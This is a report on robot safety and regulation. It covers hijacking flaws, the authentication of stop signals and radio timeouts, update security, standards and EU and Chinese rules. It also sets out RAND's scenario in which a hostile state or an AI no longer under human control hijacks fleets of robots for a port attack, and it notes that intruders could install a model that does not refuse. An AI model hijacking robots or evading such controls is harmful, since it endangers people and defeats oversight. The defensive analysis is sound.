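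Modern Robotics reports that a new public database holds 255 flaws specific to robots. Attackers can exploit two-thirds of them without a login or any action by the user. Only half of the robot flaws have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the flaws the database lists in AI software. The group that runs the database judges that about a third of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety.

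### What a hijacker gains from a better robot

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, argues that each added layer of capability gives attackers something new to attack. A device that only senses can be fooled only through its sensors, but if it also plans, moves objects and remembers, an attacker can corrupt its plans, movements and memories as well.

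A robot's connections seem to affect how easily it can be hijacked at least as much as its capability does. The largest number of exposed machines in the table are vacuum cleaners, which have few abilities but share a cloud service. A humanoid with no network connection would be much harder to hijack than any of them, however advanced its AI model. Capability matters more once a robot has been hijacked. RAND, an American policy research organisation, points out that a hacked Roomba can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid.

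Attacks also weaken the earlier objection that more capable robots don't need stronger safeguards because better AI models make fewer mistakes. That advantage disappears if an intruder replaces the model's commands. A capable model may even help the intruder, who can give it a goal instead of steering each joint. The model might refuse a harmful goal, but an intruder with full control of the robot's computer could install a different model.

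A stronger or more skilful robot needs better protection against hijacking, even if it stays in the same building and does the same work, because a hijacker can do more with it.

### Who may send a stop signal?

Anyone may press an emergency stop button, and this rarely causes trouble because they have to stand near it. But a stop signal sent by radio or over the internet can come from a stranger and reach many robots at once.

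INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes a flaw that let an outsider on the robot's network send it commands, including an emergency stop. Another flaw let an outsider disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control, so the operator might be unable to stop the robot in an emergency.

The usual remedy is *authentication*, in which the robot checks that a message comes from an approved sender. But this check can prevent a genuine stop if the approved handset has a flat battery or the only person who sees the danger has no approved handset.

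Suppose a warehouse has 100 humanoids and 10 emergencies a year in which somebody uses the remote stop. If authentication blocks 1 in 50 of these stops, the remote stop fails in one emergency every five years. Without authentication, a prankster might stop all the robots once a month, causing 1,200 needless stops a year. If 1 stop in 500 makes a robot fall on somebody, the pranks injure 2.4 people a year, so authentication is clearly better.

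The answer could be the opposite for robots on broad wheels. If only 1 stop in 100,000 injures anyone, the pranks would cause about one injury every 83 years, fewer than the emergencies that authentication leaves unprotected. Designers can put fewer restrictions on who may stop a robot when stopping it is safer.

Designers can also use both kinds of stop. Anybody can press a button on or near the robot, while the robot accepts a remote stop only from an approved device. The device can store the key so that its user doesn't have to type a password. Encryption hides a message's contents but doesn't necessarily prove who sent it, so the robot must also verify the sender. It must reject old messages too, or somebody could record a genuine one and send it again.

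### When the signal disappears

Authentication can't help if an attacker blocks the radio link, since the robot then receives no stop signal. With a *loss-of-signal timeout*, the controller regularly sends a "carry on" message, and the robot stops by itself if it goes too long without receiving one. The humanoid in the Siemens cell stopped this way each time the researchers cut its connection.

However, ordinary interference can also stop the robot. If the controller sends 10 messages a second and 1 in 100 is lost at random, a short timeout causes many false stops. A longer timeout reduces them but lets a person walk further before the robot reacts.

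| Timeout | Missing messages in a row | False stops per robot | Distance a person walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 2 | 3.6 an hour | 0.32 m |
| 0.3 seconds | 3 | 1 in 28 hours | 0.48 m |
| 0.4 seconds | 4 | 1 in 2,800 hours | 0.64 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 5 | 1 in 280,000 hours | 0.80 m |

By these figures, 0.4 seconds looks like a good choice, although a fleet of 100 robots would still have a false stop about every 28 hours. Real interference also comes in bursts. If a robot loses its signal for a full second whenever it passes behind a metal shelf, it will stop there under all four settings. A designer could improve the radio coverage, or make the robot slow down and then stop only if the signal doesn't return.

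If a robot stops whenever its controller's "carry on" messages cease, an attacker can't prevent a stop by jamming the radio, but jamming will halt every robot in range. That is a good tradeoff for a robot that can stand still safely. A drone needs a different response to losing the messages, such as landing. The messages also need authentication, or an intruder could send them in the controller's place. And if the timer that detects missing messages runs on the robot's main computer, anyone who takes over that computer can disable the timer.

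### Updates as a repair and a way in

Manufacturers need to update robots to fix security flaws, but a hijacker who can install an update can change anything in the software. The United States had to weigh both risks in July 2026, when the FCC (2026), the American communications regulator, barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from receiving the authorisation they need to be sold, unless they get an exemption. It acted on a finding by national security agencies that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" such robots or use them to spy on Americans. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that the agencies cited the Go1 service, the flaw in Unitree's newer models and a case like Azdoufal's.

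The FCC's rules would also have blocked updates to robots it had already authorised, leaving known flaws unfixed. On the same day, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) therefore allowed those robots to receive software updates until at least January 2029. The waiver allows repairs to continue, but it also leaves open the route that worried the agencies. It doesn't cover hardware changes, so a flaw in a radio chip might be harder to fix.

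### RAND's hijacking scenario

The RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) considers what could happen if someone hijacked robots on a national scale. It warns that a single software update may be enough to make millions of robots serve an enemy. In its worst case, a hostile state or an AI system that people no longer control uses *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, to break into many robots and coordinate them.

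In one scenario, attackers hijack robots, vehicles and drones to carry explosives to fuel tanks at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Repairs could be slow if robots had replaced the workers who knew how to do them.

The flaws found so far fall far short of what the port attack would require. Each affected one manufacturer's products, whereas the attack combines machines from many manufacturers and also requires explosives. But AI is making flaws easier to find. Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant, and Modern Robotics reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known bugs in existing software without hints. Manufacturers can use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do, but this helps only if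 they fix what they find.

### Do RAND's proposals work together?

Vermeer and colleagues think that the benefits of robots outweigh the risks in most settings, and they offer their technical proposals as examples that need further work. The main ones are:

- *Wired updates.* A robot accepts new software only while it is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. This keeps strangers from installing software by radio and prevents a faulty update from taking effect in the middle of a task.
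- *A closed radio.* The robot ignores wireless signals except those from authorised sources.
- *An encrypted channel for human controllers.* Authorised people can steer a robot away from danger if it malfunctions or someone hijacks it.
- *Keep-away receivers.* Transmitters at places such as oil refineries warn robots to stay at a distance.
- *Safe-shutdown receivers.* A signal makes the robot shut down in a way that avoids people first and important infrastructure second, and then go somewhere safe to await repair.

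The second proposal shuts off radio communication, and each of the next three allows it again for one purpose. The riskiest exception is the human controllers' channel, because anyone who steals a key can control the robot. RAND compares this channel to air traffic control, but a robot might obey a strange instruction that a pilot could question.

Keep-away signals are hard to authenticate because robots from every manufacturer must obey transmitters at thousands of sites. If all the transmitters shared one secret key, a single theft would compromise them all. Each transmitter could instead have its own key, and robots could verify its signals without holding a copy of that key. But robots would need to be notified when a key was stolen, and under the first proposal the notice might not reach them until they next charged.

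Designers can reduce the damage from a stolen key by restricting what each signal can do. If a signal can only make the robot slow down or stop, a thief can cause disruption but can't send the robot after anyone. RAND suggests that the keep-away receiver might also direct robots to shutdown locations, which would let a thief gather them in one place. A safer design would store those locations in the robot and use the signal only to trigger the move.

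Wired updates delay repairs, which makes a wireless stop more necessary. Suppose a hijacking spreads by radio through a warehouse of 500 robots, and the number of hijacked robots doubles every ten minutes. (This speed is a guess, because Laflamme tested this kind of spread on only two robots in one room.) The intruder would control all of them after about an hour and a half. If the robots receive updates only while charging, once every eight hours, most would not get a fix in time. A wireless stop could hold them still until staff had repaired them, as long as its receiver didn't depend on the hijacked computer.

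The wire doesn't protect against every attack, because the charging station usually downloads the software over the internet. If intruders break into the manufacturer's update server, every robot could install the intruders' software the next time it charges. The robot should therefore check that each update carries the manufacturer's digital signature, and the manufacturer should keep the signing key off the update server.

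Another of RAND's proposals avoids these conflicts because it needs no signal. Vermeer and colleagues would limit a robot's speed, range of motion and strength to what its job requires, and leave out any arms, sensors and computing power it doesn't need. If the limits are in the hardware, an intruder can't remove them remotely. But the owner also can't give the robot heavier work later by installing new software, and the ability to take on new work that way is much of the appeal of a general-purpose humanoid.

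## Standards, laws and proposals that tie safeguards to capability

RAND can recommend weaker motors and closed radios, but neither it nor standards bodies can make manufacturers adopt them. ISO's national members agree on the requirements it publishes, but manufacturers may ignore them unless a law or contract requires compliance.

Regulators can keep a robot off the market, recall it or restrict where it works, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Courts mostly act after somebody has been hurt. The jury in the Robert Williams case awarded damages but set no rules for later robots, although a large award gives other manufacturers a reason to be careful. In the EU, a revised product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for an update that makes a robot dangerous.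 Buyers can act sooner than courts, as when a carmaker refuses to accept a humanoid until its stop function has a performance level.

### Why voluntary standards decide what is sold

EU machinery law mostly sets goals, such as making a machine stable enough not to overturn or fall. Standards turn these goals into numbers and tests. Once the European Commission has listed a standard, a machine built to it counts as meeting the goals the standard covers. A manufacturer may use its own solution instead, but must then show for each hazard that the solution is good enough. Makers of walking humanoids have to do this for balance, because they have no equivalent of ISO 10218, the standard that makers of factory arms can follow.

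American regulators also rely on voluntary standards. OSHA has long overseen robots without a standard specific to them, by enforcing employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. An industry standard can serve as evidence that a hazard was recognised. For household products, federal law requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to rely on a voluntary standard rather than write its own if the voluntary standard would reduce the risk adequately and most manufacturers are likely to comply.

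The people who draft a standard therefore strongly influence which robots are sold. Many of them work for manufacturers, which know the machines best but also pay for any extra safeguards.

The FCC's restriction of July 2026 is binding, but it depends on where a robot was made rather than on what it can do, so a weak foreign-made mobile robot needs an exemption that a powerful American humanoid doesn't.

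### The missing standard for robots that balance

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots like Digit. *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots may have legs or wheels and any number of arms. Part 2 will cover installing them in a workplace.

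This definition ties the safeguards to a physical property that anyone can check by cutting the power. The robot's intelligence doesn't matter. The standard covers a two-wheeled balancing robot with a simple program but not a robot with a broad, stable base and an advanced AI model.

The standard applies only in workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access, so it does not cover humanoids in homes, shops or hospital wards. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator. This leaves out a humanoid steered by remote control, even though it could injure someone just as badly as one that steers itself.

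In June 2026 the project was at stage 30.20, meaning ISO had begun consulting its members on a committee draft. Members still have to vote on a later draft, and usually on a final one as well, which tends to take a year or more. ISO gave no expected publication date.

A study group of the IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards, looked at the wider gap. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, report that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stays upright by itself. The group found gaps in three areas:

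- *Classification.* Nobody has an agreed way to say what kind of humanoid a product is, and so which existing standards apply to it.
- *Stability.* The group calls this the critical bottleneck, because engineers lack agreed measures and tests for robots that balance.
- *Interaction with people.* A lifelike body encourages people to expect more understanding than the robot has, which is a particular worry in the care of children and old people.

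The group counted more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies. On average, the models were 163 centimetres tall and weighed 66 kilograms. The group wants an accepted safety standard before such machines work around the public or untrained people. It also notes that helping an elderly person out of bed goes beyond the current rules for collaborative robots, which allow brief or accidental contact but not a robot holding someone.

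Prather and Keller propose dividing the work, with the standards body ASTM leading on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. That seems sensible, since a safety threshold is useless without a way to test whether a robot meets it, but a delay at one organisation can hold up the others.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It binds manufacturers that sell machinery in the EU. Most household appliances come under other laws, so the robot vacuum cleaner is probably outside it. Several of its rules deal with capable robots:

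- *Learned safety functions.* If a system with "self-evolving behaviour" uses machine learning to perform a safety function, the manufacturer can't simply certify it. An independent body has to assess it.
- *Limits on what the machine may do.* A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times, and it must keep data on its safety-related decisions for a year.
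- *Supervision.* Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a function that sends information to a remote supervisor and alerts them to danger. The supervisor can stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. If this function is off, the machine must not be able to operate.
- *Tampering.* Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine has to record evidence of interventions in that software, and its controls must withstand attacks that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

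The supervision rule is most useful against errors that develop slowly. It requires robots to raise the alarm, without requiring a person to watch every robot continuously.

The rule on outside assessment depends on how the safety function works, not on how capable the robot is. Under this rule, a slow cart needs outside assessment if its only person detector is a neural network that keeps learning. A humanoid that runs on a foundation model does not need it if it stops for people using laser scanners and an ordinary safety controller.

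This makes sense because a learned detector has no established failure rate. The rule also gives manufacturers an incentive to keep the stop independent of the AI model, as Barez and his colleagues recommend.

It works less well for a robot that hands a toddler a knife. Only the foundation model's judgement could prevent this, so by the usual definition it performs a safety function. But a manufacturer that wanted to avoid outside assessment could describe it as part of the robot's ordinary controls. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that the manufacturer trains once and then never changes.

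Limiting a robot to its "defined task" raises a similar difficulty. A welding arm's task is easy to define, but if the maker of a humanoid defines its task as "household chores", the limit rules out very little.

### Overlap with the AI Act

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a machine and the machinery rules require outside assessment. Which robots face the stricter requirements therefore depends largely on the list in the Machinery Regulation. Their manufacturers must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of training data, keep logs and provide for human oversight, including a way to stop the system in a safe state. A manufacturer can cover both laws in a single assessment.

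The two laws take effect at different times. The AI Act was originally due to cover AI in products such as machines from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest, because the supporting standards were not ready. Machine builders have also pressed for the Machinery Regulation alone to cover their products. Whatever the outcome, a robot with a learned safety function will need an outside assessment from January 2027, but for at least several months it won't have to meet the AI Act's additional duties.

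### China's standards and proposals

China has produced more rules for humanoids in 2026 than anyone else, though most of them don't bind manufacturers.

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028 | August 2026 | Draft for comment |
| Six national standards on abilities and testing | Announced in October 2026, in force from 1 April 2027 | Recommended |
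| Five industry standards, including levels of intelligence | 16 November 2026 | In force, recommended |
| Ethics guidelines for robot research and development | 30 November 2026 | Guidelines |
| Nine mandatory standards on safety, data and ethics | 2 December 2026 | Proposal to start work on them |

RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026), a trade report, describes China's six national standards for humanoid robots as recommended. They set minimum abilities and a few safety limits. According to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026), an interview with one of the drafters in 北京日报 (Beijing Daily), a humanoid should be able to walk at least 1 metre per second on flat ground and grasp a rigid object in at least 90% of attempts. The recommended top speed near people is 0.5 metres per second.

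Every robot that meets the walking requirement can move at least twice as fast as recommended near people, so it needs a way to slow down around them. The protection this recommendation provides depends on how reliably the robot detects people and reacts.

The newspaper calls 0.5 metres per second a safety "red line", but a collision at that speed could still hurt. With the illustrative values used earlier for the contact formula, a humanoid with an effective mass of 60 kilograms would hit a free-standing person's chest with about 390 newtons, above the 280-newton limit. The lower speed helps more with stopping, because in the simplified walking model a robot may be able to stop from 0.5 metres per second without taking another step, but not from 1.

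One of the five industry standards grades a humanoid's intelligence from L0 to L5. The grade is based on perception, decision-making and learning, physical performance, and interaction, according to 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026). The grades are meant to help companies develop, test and choose robots, but a regulator could later tie safeguards to them. The government's August plan also calls for standard methods of grading capability, as Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports. But a scale of intelligence would be a poor guide to physical danger, because a strong humanoid that performs one fixed routine might get a low grade and still crush someone.

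China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines that, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), call for ways to intervene manually and transfer control, so that people can suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation. The guidelines apply to robots in general and don't set a failure rate for the stop function.

The nine proposed mandatory standards are at a very early stage. In *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), the industry ministry (工业和信息化部) invites comments between 3 and 9 December on whether to approve the standards projects. One of the nine is an ethics standard for humanoids that work closely with people, for instance in childcare and elderly care.

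*China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed ethics standard that the manufacturers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft. The standard would require a robot to identify itself as a robot for as long as it is on, get the user's agreement before intimate contact, and carry a tamper-proof identifier. It would also require a single control to turn off the robot's emotional mode. The robot keeps moving when this mode is off, so the control isn't an emergency stop. The proposed standards for mechanical and electrical safety will matter more for preventing injuries.

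### RAND's grid of capability and context

None of these rules sets safeguards by a robot's overall capability. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND come closer, proposing to judge each robot by what it can do and where it works, and to tighten the rules as its capability or the sensitivity of its location increases.

A robot built for one routine job, such as vacuuming, should usually be allowed in homes and offices with few rules. It might need more rules if it worked close to vulnerable people or on a military base. It should stay out of a few places, such as military command centres and the Oval Office, where the risk of spying far outweighs the labour it saves. General-purpose robots would face stricter rules, and some combinations of abilities might be too dangerous to allow anywhere in civilian life.

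One research proposal is based on *least functionality*, a computer security principle that a system should have only the functions it needs. A robot's designer would start with the minimum, and "any additional capability should be justified". Regulators would ask why a delivery robot needs hands, or why a robot that mops floors needs a microphone. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, since regulators now generally have to show that a feature is dangerous.

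They also suggest outright bans, mostly as options for governments to consider:

- Civilian robots could not carry weapons. RAND is firmest about armed, generally capable robots that run on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and recommends banning their production and sale for all civilian uses. Unarmed robots with such abilities might need a ban in some sensitive settings, or careful regulation.
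- AGI could not run the software that controls a mobile robot, car or drone. A narrower AI would do that job, though AGI could help to create it.
- AGI could not write or download a robot's control software unless a person authorised and supervised it.
- Governments could prohibit fully autonomous chains that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, if the benefits didn't justify the extreme risk.

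The ban on AGI in control software would make a hijacked robot less useful to an attacker. It might also remove a safeguard, because a narrow navigation program can't recognise dangers such as a blanket on a heater. One compromise would let a broader model veto actions but never start them. Someone who took over the model could then stop the robot from working, but couldn't make it attack anybody.

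Vermeer and colleagues want a dedicated authority to apply such rules, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. They argue for setting it up now, while designs are still cheap to change.

### Levels T0 to T5

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a July 2026 survey of AI-run robots, proposes six levels that measure how well the evidence supports trusting a robot, rather than how intelligent it is. Each level applies to a particular robot doing a specific kind of work in a specific place and under specific supervision, so a product as a whole has no level.

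| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing yet. A good demonstration doesn't count |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within independent limits on force, speed and workspace, under constant supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills that the robot performs by itself, with monitoring and a person ready to take over |
| T3 | A complete task under tested conditions, including noticing when those conditions no longer hold |
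| T4 | Several tasks, with foreseeable failures handled without immediate human help |
| T5 | Continued trust while software, tasks and sites change, because each change goes through review |

An assessor would look at five things: how well the robot does its work, the remaining risk, the engineering of its safeguards, the quality of the evidence, and how its owners manage it in use. The level can't be higher than the weakest safety-critical item allows. Suppose a humanoid deserves T4 on four of them, but its emergency stop supports only T1. Under the proposed rule it would be rated T1, even though its average is 3.4.

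A robot can also lose its level if its evidence becomes outdated, its monitoring fails, an incident remains unresolved, or somebody changes its equipment or moves it to new surroundings.

The proposal is a version of the claim that safeguards must grow with capability. A robot that takes on more responsibility reaches a higher level only if its engineering, evidence and management are correspondingly stronger. But the survey doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable at each level or who should check. It leaves the thresholds to future standards for particular uses and states that the levels are not a certification scheme.

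### How the three robots fare

Applying both proposals to the vacuum cleaner, the fenced arm and the humanoid gives rather different results.

| | RAND's grid | T levels |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner in a flat | Few rules | Perhaps T3, if tests support it and strangers can't take control |
| Fenced factory arm | Few rules, as a specialised machine | T1, or as high as T4 on another reading |
| Humanoid in a home | Strict rules | T0 until someone has evidence for that use |

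RAND's grid works well for the vacuum cleaner, allowing it in an ordinary flat but not in a command centre, where its camera matters more than its weak motors. The rule on justifying capabilities also suits this case. The flaw that gave Sammy Azdoufal access to thousands of DJI vacuum cleaners would have mattered less if the machines had lacked microphones, which they hardly needed for cleaning floors. However well the machines cleaned, their owners' inadequate control over them would have limited their T level.

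The fenced arm counts as low in capability on RAND's grid because it is a specialised machine and RAND is mainly concerned with hijacking. Yet the arm can kill, and its gate interlock needs PL d. Replacing ordinary machine safety with the grid would therefore be dangerous, but Vermeer and colleagues intend it as an addition, for robots that engineers have already designed to be safe.

The T levels are also ambiguous, because they are supposed to rate evidence but partly rate independence as well. The survey's example of T1 is a guarded industrial sequence in a restricted workspace. It also says that a narrow industrial system could support a T4 claim, which is hard to reconcile with its definition of T4, since that requires several tasks. An arm that had made the same weld for twenty years without hurting anyone would have excellent evidence of safety but might still be rated T1.

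Both proposals are stricter on the humanoid than on the other two. Its intelligence alone wouldn't raise its T level. According to the survey, a robot with a highly general model may remain at T1 or T2 if its monitoring or fallback is poor. Evidence from a warehouse also wouldn't apply in a nursery. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which the humanoid needed far stronger safeguards when it moved from one to the other.

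RAND's rule on justifying capabilities is harder to apply to humanoids, because buyers want them for jobs that nobody has listed yet, and almost any finger or sensor would be useful for one of those jobs. A regulator could make more progress by asking the manufacturer to justify the robot's capabilities by the jobs it advertises. A manufacturer that advertises folding laundry and carrying cups would have to explain why the robot's arms can lift 30 kilograms.

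### Measuring capability

A rule based on capability needs a way to measure it. Weight, speed and force are easy to measure, and an inspector with a scale and a force sensor could quickly sort robots into ISO's two classes. Range of tasks is much harder to measure for a robot that accepts any spoken instruction, and the result depends on how somebody asks. The models that Sun, Leet and colleagues studied refused far less often once they controlled a robot, so a tester who used only text would have misjudged them.

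AGI is harder still, because there is no agreed test for it. If the law banned it from control software, manufacturers could claim that their model fell just short. Companies would also have reasons to describe the same robot as highly intelligent in advertisements and as a simple appliance to regulators.

Rating evidence avoids part of this problem, because an assessor only has to decide whether tests support the manufacturer's intended use of a humanoid, not how intelligent it is. Someone still has to judge whether the tests resemble a real kitchen.

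### When an update changes the robot

A manufacturer can add new skills to thousands of robots overnight, and a safety rating based on the old software may then be wrong. Repeating every test after each update isn't practical, because a company that updated its software every month would never finish the four-month fleet trial needed to support PL d.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests examining what each change to a robot affects. A minor change needs tests only of the functions it affects, while a change to the robot's body, its core behaviour or the dangers around it may need a new evaluation. This is reasonable, but it relies on someone recognising which changes are minor, and even a small adjustment to a vision model could make it miss kneeling people.

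The Machinery Regulation addresses part of the problem with its rule on *substantial modification*. Anyone who changes a machine in a way its manufacturer didn't plan takes on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a danger that requires new protective measures. A factory that installed outside software to double a robot arm's speed could take on these duties. Updates the manufacturer planned don't count, so the rule gives less protection when a company expands its own robots' abilities.

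Hardware limits hold up better than software limits because a software update can't make a weak motor strong. This is a reason to attach the strictest rules to physical features and to handle software through reviews of evidence.

### Bans that are hard to verify

Vermeer and colleagues raise objections to the bans they propose. Governments, companies and users would first have to agree that a ban was necessary. Dishonest manufacturers might ignore it, and honest ones might design robots that met its wording but defeated its purpose. There might also be too many robots for inspectors to check.

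An inspector can check a ban on gun mounts by looking at the robot, but can't see what software it will run next week. RAND therefore suggests limiting the computing power inside robots so that they can't run a very large model. This limit works only together with RAND's restrictions on wireless control, because a robot with an open radio link could take commands from a model running in a data centre.

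### Useful robots that never reach anyone

The abilities that make a robot dangerous often also make it useful. RAND concludes that there are few, if any, ways to restrict combinations of abilities everywhere without a real economic cost. It wants governments to weigh that cost, including the effect on American manufacturers' ability to compete. It also warns that Chinese dominance of the robot market would increase the risks to American national security.

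Banning a type of robot could also harm people's health. Suppose that a ban on humanoids that lift patients prevents 10 injuries a year from falls and crushing, but that the robots would have spared nurses 40 back injuries. Judged only by the number of injuries, the ban does more harm than good. It might still be justified if the patients' injuries were much worse, or if patients had less choice about the risk than nurses.

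A regulator could take a middle course between a ban and a free market by allowing such a robot first in a few hospitals, with trained staff beside it, and extending the permission as evidence accumulates. Patients elsewhere would have to wait, and the hospitals that went first would bear more of the risk.
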